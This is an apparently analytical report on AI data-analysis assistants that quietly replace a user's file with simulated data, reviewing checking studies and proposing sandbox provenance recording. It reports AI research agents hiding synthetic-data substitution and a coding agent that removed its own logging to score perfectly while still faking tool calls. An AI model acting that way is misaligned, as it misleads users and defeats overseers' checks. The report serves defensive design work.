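| Codex | ? | ? | ? | Shared snapshots omit commands and output | ? | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Microsoft Analyst | Narrated steps, then chart and summary | One click per step while it works | ? | ? | ? | Microsoft, March 2025; Microsoft, undated |
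| Claude | ? | ? | ? | Public links omit attached files | ? | Anthropic, undated |
| Gemini app | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | None |
| Looker with Code Interpreter | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Google Cloud, undated |
| Sana | ? | One click on "Done" | ? | ? | Charts as images | Sana, undated |
| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | Workbook and sidebar | One click on a cell shows any formula | Cell references in formulas | Formulas stay in the workbook | Workbook keeps formulas | OpenAI, May 2026 |

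The column for source and row count contains the least, although that information would have helped the clinic manager most. The manager knew the spreadsheet had 1,240 appointments, so a row count of 1,000 beside the chart, supplied by the software that ran the code, would have been a reason to stop. The manager could have read that count without knowing Python.

### Whether each kind of transparency exposes the clinic's data

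A manager with access to the code could have learned that the data was simulated, but only by opening the code behind the first chart and reading the comment there. The code for the follow-up answer would not have shown this.

A narrated account would probably have missed the substitution, because the fallback was in the same program as the attempt to read the file. A step called "Loading appointment records" would have described what the model intended to do. If the program had crashed and the model had then written a second one to generate patients, the substitution would more likely have appeared in the narration, because creating the data would have been a separate step.

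The reliability of a data source label depends on what produces it. If the model writes "Source: appointments.csv" under the chart, the label can repeat the same mistaken assumption as the rest of the answer. A software record of the files the program opened would be empty for this chart. Using approved sources doesn't solve the problem, because a program can fail to reach an approved database and use its fallback, just as the clinic's program did.

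The manager could also have used the Data plugin's sample request to ask the assistant to show the data. That would have worked if the assistant had displayed the rows, but if it had only described the data in writing, it could have repeated the claim that the data came from 1,240 appointments.

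## Estimating what readers catch from charts and prose

A researcher could measure how many people would notice the clinic's simulated patients by showing readers a set of analyses, some of which secretly use simulated data, and counting how many of the simulated ones they question. The studies in this section instead tested people and models on other kinds of fault, or describe faults that people missed in ordinary work. They still allow a rough estimate, because the checkers had different things to look at, from prose alone to a complete log.

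*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. Online sources can confirm a historical date, but no website lists how many patients missed appointments at the clinic. The manager could look up national rates, but the simulated rates would probably match them, because the model most likely learned from similar sources.

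### Prose without the code

The closest study to the clinic manager's situation is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, by Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu of the University of California, Davis. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development who had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a hypothetical television company. A language model had written and run the code, but the participants saw only a written account of its methods and results.

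The set-up encouraged careful reading. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before they listed its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 base pay.

Even so, the group didn't detect any flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person, and all ten people missed some of those that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. In one task, the model looked for the best level of advertising and other sales drivers only within the range the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that this excluded spending more than ever before, an obvious option in marketing. Most participants also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays.

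Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Of the flaws participants found, 72 per cent involved data science, so they could sometimes criticise technical material. They were better at objecting to something in the explanation than at noticing something it left out. For example, when the task was to add new variables that might predict sales, no one named any that the model should have included.

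That pattern suggests that readers may miss undisclosed simulation, which is also an omission. The clinic's summary omits the fact that the patients don't exist.

One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained that there was no data or illustration behind a result and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". In the clinic's case, the two-bar chart might have satisfied this complaint without revealing the problem, which the working table would have exposed.

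Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 more people, using new AI responses, to see whether a better layout would help. They divided every explanation into clearly separated steps. For half of each person's tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different statistical model.

Separating the steps clearly helped on one task, which asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model had tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw separate steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the earlier survey. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them from a simple mistake. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, where people who saw them found the most flaws, but those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

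The groups are very small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p ≈ 0.14 for the difference between eight of nine and five of ten, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The result is a good reason to try separate steps in a product, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

The study also offers only indirect evidence about simulated data. Virk and Liu planted none, and they reviewed every explanation, correcting any that did not faithfully describe the code. Their participants were therefore judging flawed analyses that had been described accurately. The clinic manager, by contrast, has a misleading account of an analysis that never used the clinic's records.

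If the clinic's assistant had written "Step 1: I couldn't open your file, so I generated 1,000 patients" on a separate line, the problem would have been about as obvious as the single test price, and most readers who saw it would probably have objected. If the assistant had instead written "Step 1: I loaded your appointment records", separating the steps would only have made a false statement easier to read.

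Unlike the participants, who were looking at a fictional company, the manager may know from years of running the clinic roughly how many patients miss appointments. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might find more errors in their usual work. But the manager would notice the simulated rates only if they were far enough from the real ones to look wrong, and a model that guesses well can produce rates that are close.

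### With the code in view

If the prose isn't enough, reading the code might help. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The researchers built a prototype that gave easy access to the explanation, code, original data and intermediate tables. Most of the analyses contained real mistakes, such as counting every returned unit when the question was about distinct products.

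The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. In 41 of the 52, they began by working out what the AI had done. Once they suspected a problem, they often checked whether the data made sense. One person noticed that an analysis of Nivea products had left out a separate brand called Nivea Men, then filtered the original table to confirm it. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films and went back to question how the AI had understood the dataset.

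Several participants used the explanation and code to trace where the values in a table came from. An analyst who did this with the clinic's chart would probably either find the line that sets the two rates or open the working table and notice that the dates were missing.

Checks like these take time. The participants had about 40 minutes for the main tasks, or roughly 17 minutes per analysis, including time to get to know each dataset. They had also just completed a practice task with a deliberate error, and their only job was to decide whether the AI was right. An analyst who opens a colleague's chart five minutes before a meeting has less time and isn't looking for errors.

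Some participants wrongly reassured themselves that the AI's answer was correct. One used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, saw that the result table matched, and accepted a wrong answer. The clinic's analysis would pass the same check because its code, output and prose all agree. To find the problem, the analyst has to compare them with the clinic's spreadsheet.

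Thirteen of the 22 participants were no more than "somewhat comfortable" with programming. Not knowing Python didn't always prevent people from following an analysis. One participant who had never used it did so by translating the steps into SQL. But others felt less sure of their conclusions because they couldn't fully understand the code. Some also distrusted the intermediate tables because they couldn't tell how these had been made.

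Gu and colleagues studied how analysts check answers, so their study doesn't provide a success rate. Participants raised a possible issue in 34 of the 52 checks, but some of those suspicions may have been wrong. The participants were also professional data analysts who had the original data beside the answer.

People with less experience can submit made-up data even when the code that creates it is in front of them. In *LLMs are bad and dangerous for learning how to code*, a note to students, Andrew Heiss (2026), who teaches data visualisation, describes an "alarming increase" in assignments with entirely fake data. A student uploads a picture of a chart and asks ChatGPT for code to recreate it. ChatGPT doesn't have the dataset, so it writes code that makes up example data, and the student pastes that code into the assignment.

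Heiss gives an example in R, the programming language the class uses. The function `rnorm` generates 1,000 figures for school spending per child, with an average of $1,000 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $800. Another function assigns each figure to a random region of the United States. The code runs and draws a histogram. With those settings, about one figure in ten would be below zero, which makes no sense for spending on a child, so the chart also contains a clue that the data are made up.

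Heiss reports that several students have submitted final projects with made-up data, and suspects they believe the data is real because the code runs. That is plausible, but some may never have read the code, and others may have known the data was made up and hoped to get away with it. Heiss doesn't say how many students were involved, so a rate can't be calculated from this account.

Heiss can recognize the fabrication from the code, knowing what `rnorm` does and which datasets the class is supposed to use. A student without that knowledge may take a successful run as evidence that the data are genuine. The clinic manager would be in the student's position after opening the code, except that it includes a plain-English comment about sample data. Reading that comment might be enough for the manager to understand what happened, but a manager who saw 15 lines of Python and closed the panel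 would be no better off.

### A mistake that the chart contradicted

Experts can miss a bad number even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a July 2026 post by Andy Cotgreave on How to Speak Data, describes an episode of *Chart Chat*, an online show in which four visualisation professionals discuss charts. All four had remade a chart about active workers and retirees. One, Steve, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a dashboard with large headline figures above the chart.

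One headline gave the size of the "peak worker surplus", the largest gap between workers and retirees, and dated it to 2008. The presenters said they were impressed with Claude's work, and nobody questioned the figure during the show.

On an informal call afterwards, an attendee said she was still worried about hallucinations, and someone asked Steve whether he was sure his version had no errors. He checked and found that Claude had got the subtraction wrong and the 2008 surplus was really 2.4 million. But everyone on the call missed a larger mistake. The surplus peaked at 5.1 million in 2001, not in 2008, and the chart plainly showed the widest gap between its two lines in 2001. Cotgreave noticed this only while writing the post.

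Steve improved the dashboard over several versions, but each one kept the wrong figure because the headlines were hard-coded values. Cotgreave thinks the attractive styling distracted everyone, and admits that any of them could have made the same mistake.

This error should have been easier to catch than the clinic's, because the chart was right and a viewer could have disproved the headline by looking for the widest gap. The clinic's bars, test and summary all come from the same invented table and don't contradict each other. Nobody on the call was running a formal test, but a colleague's specific question led to a check after expert attention throughout the show had not.

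Even an expert can't see some errors in a chart. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes a test in which an AI agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The values in its figure were within a few per cent of the correct ones, close enough to pass visual inspection, but its code had left out a correction for how much of each grid cell was land. The data in that test were real, but simulated data equally close to the truth would look just as convincing.

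### A model as auditor

A second model might be able to do some of this checking. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that do machine-learning research and write papers on the results. They found undisclosed synthetic data in their experiments and tested whether a model could detect faults in such papers.

In one experiment, the researchers asked each system to build a program that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject". They secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels in the dataset they supplied. Even a program that had learned the sorting rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest that something had gone wrong.

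Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each ran 20 times. In one run, Agent Laboratory made its own synthetic dataset, and in another it used only part of the data supplied. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data or used only part of it in five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't say so. Reported accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent in four of those five runs.

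The researchers knew those scores were impossible because they had reversed the labels themselves. Someone who read only the paper might have taken the scores for a breakthrough. Agent Laboratory's synthetic run was harder to spot because its result of 66 per cent was unremarkable against an expected limit of 70. The explanation was in the logs, where the system had written that synthetic data would allow faster training or prototyping.

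Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit a set of 200 projects for each of four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the results that looked best on the test data. Half the projects in each set contained the fault. The researchers gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

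| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects it flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects it flagged by mistake | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code helped with all four faults, most with leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent. This is encouraging for the clinic because its problem, like leaked test data, leaves evidence in the code.

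However, the four faults didn't include undisclosed synthetic data, so 74 per cent isn't a detection rate for it. The researchers also inserted some of the rarer faults by hand and altered the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier or harder to find than natural ones. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same logs, but they too would struggle to find evidence missing from a paper.

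The false alarms would also be a bigger problem in normal use, where most analyses are sound. Suppose a company runs 1,000 analyses and 50 have a fault. At the rates in the right-hand column, the auditor would flag 39 of the 50, along with 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. With the papers alone, about one in 19 would be correct, hardly better than picking analyses at random. If the product showed users every flag, they would soon learn to ignore the flags.

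### Asking the assistant to check itself

Most users don't have a separate auditor, but they can ask the assistant to check its own work. Nate Rosidi tried this with versions of GPT-5.6 and ordinary business questions in KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*.

One file listed 40 orders. ChatGPT answered that only 22 of 50 had delivery dates and that the other 28 were still pending. The 22 was correct, but no code in the session had produced the 50 or the 28. A reader who checked the addition would have found nothing wrong, because 22 and 28 add up to 50.

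Rosidi pasted the whole answer into a new session, attached the same file and asked the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives. The model ran code and corrected the 50 to 40 and the 28 to 18, but it approved two more serious mistakes. The first was an average delivery time of 2.6 days, counted from dispatch, when customers waited about 6.1 days from placing their orders. The second was the claim that deliveries were getting faster. Most of the newest orders hadn't arrived yet, so the average for the latest week included only the quick ones.

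A review of another answer made it worse. ChatGPT had compared the heights of Olympic medallists and other athletes and concluded that height barely mattered, without saying that it had dropped 226 of the file's 352 rows because they had no height. The reviewing session, which ran no code, didn't mention the missing heights either. It gave 175.5 cm as the corrected average for non-medallists, a figure that no consistent grouping of the file produces, and changed the conclusion to say that taller athletes did seem to win more medals.

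This is a single small trial, but it suggests when a review is worth requesting. The successful correction came from counting rows in the original file, and a similar count could expose the clinic's data too.

If the clinic manager asks for a review in the original chat, the model may recalculate the result from the simulated table and confirm its answer. In a new chat without the spreadsheet, the model can only judge whether the rates are plausible, which they are, because a similar model chose them.

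The manager would do better to start a new chat, attach the spreadsheet, and ask for the analysis again without pasting in the first answer. If the code opens the file, the new analysis will use all 1,240 appointments and show the real rates, and the manager can compare the two charts. If the file name causes the same error as before, the model could write a similar fallback and reproduce the original result. The manager can guard against this by asking the assistant to display a few rows and comparing them with the spreadsheet.

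Some assistants also look at the charts they make, but they can still miss a problem. Posit, a data analysis software company, built a test called bluffbench to measure how well models interpret their own charts. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) describe secretly altering well-known datasets and asking models to plot and interpret them. In one dataset, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. The models drew the chart correctly but described the usual relationship, the opposite of what the chart showed.

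*LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports that simple remedies didn't help much. Extra thinking time made no difference on the altered datasets, and neither did telling the model to write itself a note about the chart first. A second copy of the model, which described the chart without seeing the conversation, was fairly accurate. Its descriptions were little help because the main model could overrule them, and it usually treated them as doubtful or ignored them.

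A footnote to the same post describes a problem much closer to the clinic's. Gemini 3 Pro often created synthetic datasets and plotted those instead of the data it had been given, so Altman and Couch didn't trust its accuracy scores as a measure of how well it could read charts.

New models soon did much better on the test. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. So the 2025 results shouldn't count against current assistants.

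In July, Posit (2026) introduced a harder version with subtler and more realistic faults. In one example, someone has filled in missing cholesterol values for patients at one study site, and those points form a perfectly straight line in an otherwise scattered chart. Other charts contain stuck sensors or mixed-up units. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16 per cent. Models usually mentioned a fault when Posit made it more obvious, so the company thinks they couldn't see the subtle ones, rather than that they saw them and didn't mention them. Newer models may have improved at this too.

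Better chart reading would help when simulated data look strange, like the negative school spending in Heiss's example, but not with the clinic's two bars. Bluffbench measures whether a model notices data that contradict its expectations, and the clinic's data came from those expectations.

### How far to rely on each checker

A designer should assume that most non-programmers will miss undisclosed simulation if they see only a chart and a few sentences. Another general warning is unlikely to change this, because Virk and Liu's participants had one on every task. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking results. For the clinic, useful guidance would name something the manager already knows, such as the number of appointments in the file.

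Analysts have a much better chance if they have the code, the source file and enough time to compare them. At the pace in Gu and colleagues' study, checking 20 charts would take more than five and a half hours. A company that doesn't have that much time should choose which charts to check by the decisions that depend on them, because how polished a chart looks doesn't show whether its data are real.

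A model with access to logs and code can help choose which analyses a person should read first, but its approval shouldn't count as proof that the data are real. Ordinary software can record whether a running program reads the user's file or calls a random number generator, but that record wouldn't show that a delivery time was measured from the wrong date.

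## Recording where each value came from

The sandbox's operating system handles every request to open a file, so it could have logged those requests. Anyone checking the log could have seen that the clinic's program never opened the spreadsheet, without reading the code or asking the model.

Software has to make this record while the code runs, because a running program overwrites its intermediate values. Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed (2026) point out in *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* that nobody can later recover information that wasn't captured at the time. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for multi-step AI work, in which the system that executes the steps also keeps the provenance, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from logs.

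The recorder also has to be out of reach of the model's code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment with a coding agent that could modify itself. Researchers scored the agent on how rarely its model faked a tool call. Each real call logged a marker. The model imitated this marker in its own writing whenever it only pretended to use a tool, so a script could find the fakes by searching for the imitations. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score while its model continued to fake calls. Zhou's own pipeline, which analyses X-ray telescope data, uses an operating-system sandbox to keep its agents away from the code that checks them.

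### Following files and tables

A recorder in the operating system logs any file that code opens, whether the code is in Python or another language. ReproZip, one of the tools that Abramyan and colleagues review, works at this level. It could show that a program had opened the clinic's spreadsheet, but not whether any of the rows reached the chart.

To find out where a value came from, the recorder has to track tables inside Python. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The programmer can call a recording function whenever one table produces another. The recording software can also replace the usual table operations with versions that log what they did. Or it can copy each table before and after an operation and compare the two, which uses a lot of memory.

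A chat assistant shouldn't depend on explicit recording calls, because the model writing the code could leave them out. Replacing ordinary operations with versions that record provenance avoids this. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) wraps tables in objects that record provenance when code uses them normally. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) is a Jupyter notebook plugin that intercepts the notebook's variables, the pandas library and the functions that open files.

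### Four labels and a rule for combining them

The recorder gives each value one or more origin labels.

| Label | Where the value came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File | A file the user uploaded | The clinic's `missed` column |
| Fetched | A connected source, such as a company database | Last year's appointments from the booking system |
| Typed | A constant in the code | `0.18` |
| Generated | The code itself, usually through a random number generator | An imaginary patient |

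The labels also need to include "unknown" for any value whose source can't be identified. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) uses a similar set of labels for measurements in a materials laboratory. The system marks a value "Reader" if software extracted it from an instrument file, "Derived" if the server calculated it from other stored values, "Manual" if a person typed it, and "Unknown" if it arrived without a source. If someone edits a "Reader" value by hand, its label changes to "Manual".

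To recognise uploads, the recorder uses a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The whole procedure is short:

```
on upload(file):
    remember its fingerprint and number of rows

on read(path):
    if the fingerprint matches an upload:    label {file}; number the rows
    else if the code wrote this file:        restore the labels saved with it
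    else:                                    label {unknown}

on reply from a connected source:            label {fetched}; number the rows
on constant in the code:                     label {typed}
on call to a random generator:               label {generated}
on new table whose rows come from no source
   and are not written out in the code:      add {generated}; count its rows

on result = operation(inputs):
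    labels(result) = union of labels(inputs)
    rows(result)   = numbered rows that contributed

on write(path, table):                       save its labels with the fingerprint
on chart or printed value:                   report its labels and row counts
```

A union contains every label found on any of the inputs. If code divides a total from the user's file by a population figure from a database, the result is labeled both "file" and "fetched".

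In the clinic example, the recorder fingerprints the spreadsheet and records its 1,240 rows. The attempt to read `appointments.csv` fails, so nothing receives the "file" label. The two miss rates are typed constants. The loop that follows builds 1,000 rows that don't come from any source, so the table is "generated" as well as "typed", and both labels pass through the counting to the two bars. The recorder reports that 0 of the 1,240 uploaded rows were used and 1,000 rows were generated.

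That program never calls a random number generator, so a recorder that checked only for random numbers would have missed the simulation. The procedure therefore has a separate rule for new tables.

The labels stay with the table in the sandbox's memory, so the follow-up answer of 74 avoidable visits is also labeled "generated". A number that the model writes without running code never passes through the sandbox, so the recorder has no label for it.

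### Random numbers used on real data

The union rule mislabels the results of some ordinary statistical operations. If the manager asks for 200 appointments to check by hand, `df.sample(200)` calls a random generator, so the rule adds the label "generated" to 200 real rows. The same happens in a train-test split, where code randomly sets aside part of the data to test a prediction.

Bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much a result might vary by chance, causes a bigger version of the problem. The code draws 1,240 appointments at random from the spreadsheet, putting each one back before the next draw, and might repeat this 1,000 times. That produces 1.24 million rows, all copied from the spreadsheet. One round includes only about 784 different appointments, because some are drawn more than once. The recorder should count distinct rows across all the rounds. If it counts only one round, it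 will report that the analysis left out a third of the file.

The solution is to distinguish random numbers that choose rows from random numbers that fill cells. If the code uses random numbers only to choose rows, the result keeps the original table's labels and row numbers, and the lineage records that the choice was random. This exception has to depend on what the code chooses from, because `rng.choice(["attended", "missed"], 1240)` also chooses at random, but it chooses from two typed words and produces 1,240 simulated outcomes.

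Code can also shuffle only one column. Every value is still real, but most values in that column are now matched to the wrong patient. Statisticians do this deliberately in a permutation test to see what differences would appear if reminders had no effect. If the shuffled table were charted by mistake, all its labels would still read "file". To detect rows that combine values from different appointments, the recorder has to keep row numbers for each column.

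### Simulated tables that come back as files

Suppose the model saves the 1,000 imaginary patients as `clean_appointments.csv` and loads that file in the next step. A recorder that gave the label "file" to everything it read would treat these patients as the clinic's data. The fingerprint prevents this because the new file's fingerprint matches no upload, and the recorder still has the labels it saved when the code wrote the file.

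*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a similar method for AI agents that store information and retrieve it later. Its monitor, NeuroTaint, keeps the labels with the stored information, even when the agent restarts. Zhou's pipeline also prevents numbers in a report from being based on the output of a run on synthetic data or on anything calculated from that output.

Files that leave the product are harder to track. If the manager downloads the simulated table and uploads it next quarter, the service can recognise it only if it kept the fingerprint. Opening the file in Excel and saving it again may change the fingerprint without changing any values. The service could also fingerprint the values in each column, which would still match after a change of format. If every column had been edited, though, the recorder would treat the simulated table as a new upload.

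### Typed numbers that are and aren't data

The last line of the clinic program multiplies by 100 to get percentages. Under the union rule, that 100 would be enough to label the chart "typed", even if every row came from the real spreadsheet. Most charts would carry the label for similar reasons, and readers would learn to ignore it.

The recorder could instead list constants applied to data separately from constants used in place of data. If the code counts patients as late when `minutes_late > 15`, the 15 is a threshold applied to a column from the file, while `national_average = 5100` supplies a value that might appear as a bar in a chart. A constant should count as a threshold only if the code compares it with data from a file or a connected source. The clinic program's invented rates don't qualify, because the comparison that uses them, `i < round(500 * r)`, tests only a loop counter,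 `i`.

Even a genuine threshold may be wrong, since the clinic might count patients as late after 10 minutes when the model guessed 15. Zhou's pipeline accepts a reported number if it appears in the user's request. A chat assistant could use the same test to tell which constants came from the manager and which from the model, but a simple search for "15" would also match a request that mentions 15 branches.

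Typed values can also be real data. The model may have seen the first few rows of the spreadsheet and could copy them into its code. "Typed" would still be the right label, since the model might have copied the values incorrectly.

### Tables with more than one origin

Suppose 160 of the 1,240 appointments have no entry in the `missed` column and the code fills them at random. The column is labeled "file" and "generated", but it would have the same labels if the code had invented 1,239 of the entries. The recorder therefore needs to report how many values came from each source, in this case 1,080 from the file and 160 generated by the code.

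It should also keep separate counts for each bar. If the spreadsheet included only patients who received reminders, the model might simulate a comparison group of the same size. Half the data in the chart would be real, but the effect of reminders, which the manager asked about, would depend on the invented half.

Code sometimes uses a file only for its number of rows. For example, `rng.random(len(df)) < 0.12` creates one simulated outcome for each row in the spreadsheet. A simple union would include "file" among the simulated outcomes' sources, although none of the real outcomes contributed. The recorder should ignore inputs that only set the size of a table.

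For some operations, such as predictions from a complicated statistical model, the recorder can't determine which inputs affected which results. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) describes the simplest assumption, that every input contributed to every output. FlowBook is similarly cautious and counts reading a variable as reading everything reachable from it. This suits FlowBook because the worst result is an unnecessary warning. In a provenance display, labeling too many values "generated" also causes false alarms, but labeling too many "file" makes invented numbers look real. If the recorder can't show that uploaded rows contributed to a result, it should mark their use as unknown.

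### The record in a standard format

If a company stores these labels in its own format, other companies' dashboards might not be able to read them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has published a shared format. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is the formal standard, and its *PROV Model Primer* (2013) is an introduction.

PROV has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a spreadsheet or a chart. An activity, such as running a program, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. In the primer's example, a blogger suspects a mistake in a newspaper's crime chart and follows the record back to a government dataset.

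For the clinic's chart, the record could look like this:

```
entity(clinic:upload, [clinic:rows=1240])
entity(clinic:program)
entity(clinic:patients, [clinic:rows=1000, clinic:origin="generated"])
entity(clinic:chart)
activity(clinic:run)
agent(clinic:assistant)

used(clinic:run, clinic:program, -)
wasGeneratedBy(clinic:patients, clinic:run, -)
wasGeneratedBy(clinic:chart, clinic:run, -)
wasDerivedFrom(clinic:chart, clinic:patients)
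wasAssociatedWith(clinic:run, clinic:assistant, -)
```

The record links the chart to the imaginary patients, and the patients to the program that generated them. It also lists the spreadsheet, but nothing connects the spreadsheet to the chart.

In PROV, `wasGeneratedBy` means only that an activity produced something, so it would also describe a chart of real appointments. The origin label therefore needs its own field, here `clinic:origin`.

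Using the standard doesn't make a record accurate. PROV describes provenance "as asserted", according to the documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the standard, meaning that a record is somebody's account of what happened. If the model wrote the record, it could add a false line saying that the program used the spreadsheet, and the record would still be valid PROV. The standard lets a record name its source by grouping statements into a "bundle" that has its own provenance. A buyer should check that this source is the sandbox and not the model.

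### What existing systems cover and cost

Tools for this kind of tracking existed by 2015, when *YesWorkflow* described noWorkflow, which recorded the history of Python scripts without requiring scientists to change them. Notebooks are harder to track because people can run cells in any order and overwrite variables. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) covers several tools that record the history of notebooks, including MLProvLab and ProvBook.

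Three recent systems have published measurements of how much they slow the code down:

| System | What it follows | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBook, by Freund and colleagues | Variables, table columns and files | Median of 26 milliseconds per cell of code | 61 public notebooks |
| DSLog, by Zhao and Krishnan | Every value in a NumPy array | Up to 5 times slower for value-by-value operations, 44 times for totals and similar operations | Arrays of up to 100 million values |
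| CompProv, by Abramyan and colleagues | Every arithmetic operation in a Java program | 2.1 to 10.4 times slower | Two benchmark workloads |

The figures aren't directly comparable because these systems use different languages and workloads, and *ProvLight* (2023) noted that the field had no well-established benchmarks for this overhead. Still, the figures suggest that tracking individual values adds far more overhead than tracking columns.

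Recording where each value came from would add little delay for a small spreadsheet. Zhao and Krishnan's system added less than 50 seconds to operations that combined about 100 million values. At the same rate, the delay for the clinic's spreadsheet, which has about 5,000 values, would be a few thousandths of a second. FlowBook's delay was under half a second for 98 per cent of notebook cells, though it was much longer in a notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte table. A product could track individual values in small uploads and only columns and row counts in large databases.

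None of the three is ready to use in a chat assistant. FlowBook records which columns each cell reads and changes, but it is designed to detect out-of-date results, not simulated data. DSLog works only with NumPy, whereas a pandas table can contain dates and text as well as numbers. Developers would have to add the origin labels and the exceptions for random selection.

Systems for AI agents often record larger steps. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include prompts, model responses and the tools an agent uses. The paper demonstrates this on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model helps choose the settings for each new layer and one bad decision can affect the next. Researchers can use this record to trace a faulty layer back to an earlier response. In a chat assistant, however, the whole clinic program might count as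 one use of the Python tool. The record would then include the code and its output, but not the step between them where the substitution happened.

Penkov and Shen's laboratory notebook records the source of each stored number. Before they redesigned it, they examined 26 numbers people had typed in during six studies. Thirteen matched the attached instrument files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in the files. In two other studies, AI agents had named their source files in the text but hadn't entered any results in the table of values.

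For each value, the new version stores the source file and the version of the software that read it, and can read the file again later to see whether the value changes. Penkov and Shen tested it on two studies recorded by agents. All 46 stored values had a source, and none changed when the system repeated the reading. The test was small, and the agents had instructions not to type in numbers themselves. It shows that a complete record is possible when the agents cooperate.

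### Checking the code instead

A static scan, which doesn't run the code, could find the clinic program's fallback, its typed-in rates and its comment about sample data. Abramyan and colleagues describe Vamsa, a more specialised static scan that identifies which dataset columns a script used to build a prediction model.

A static scan can warn about the fallback before anyone sees a chart. But it can't detect whether the file loaded, so it would give the same warning even if the program used all 1,240 real appointments. Scanning for random number generators would also flag every bootstrap. Zhou's pipeline handles this uncertainty by sending random generators and hard-coded lists to a second model for review instead of rejecting them automatically.

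Zhou planted 65 defects of various kinds in the pipeline's analysis tools. The automatic checks, which included the scan and test runs, missed 47 of them. The second model, which reviews the code, caught 46 of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. That rejection rate may be acceptable for a tool that scientists will use many times, but not for everyday questions in a chat.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared a model with an automatic check that traced each reported number to a results file and a log. In 49 of the faulty reports, the report, results file and log did not all agree, and the automatic check caught every one. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. The automatic check caught none of these, while the model flagged 23, usually by working out the answer from the code. The model also flagged 12 of 74 supposedly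 sound reports, although 8 of those flags identified real mistakes in how Dong had built the test.

The clinic's chart is like the 25 consistent reports, because its code, output and summary agree. A sandbox recorder would still detect the problem, since it makes its own record of the files and rows used instead of comparing documents afterwards. It wouldn't detect a wrong formula or a mix-up between the two groups, but a model reading the code might. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, similarly warns that tracking where values go can miss a wrong interpretation of a tool's output.

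A fixed rule can determine whether a row came from an upload, and ordinary software answers such questions more dependably than a model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a rule-based checker and two model judges the same evidence about research claims, many with deliberate faults. The checker was right in all 504 cases and was about nine to ten times faster than the models, which were right in 458 and 385.

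Researchers already use models to classify data when they have no such record. *YouRA* (2026) used two AI coding tools to decide whether the data behind 90 AI-written papers was real, synthetic or fabricated. Three systems had each written 30 of the papers, and both tools classified the data as real in 27, 17 and 11 of them, respectively. In a separate check of the same systems' papers, people confirmed 64 of 85 automated flags for faked results. This suggests that about a quarter of such flags are wrong, but doesn't show how many faked results the models missed.

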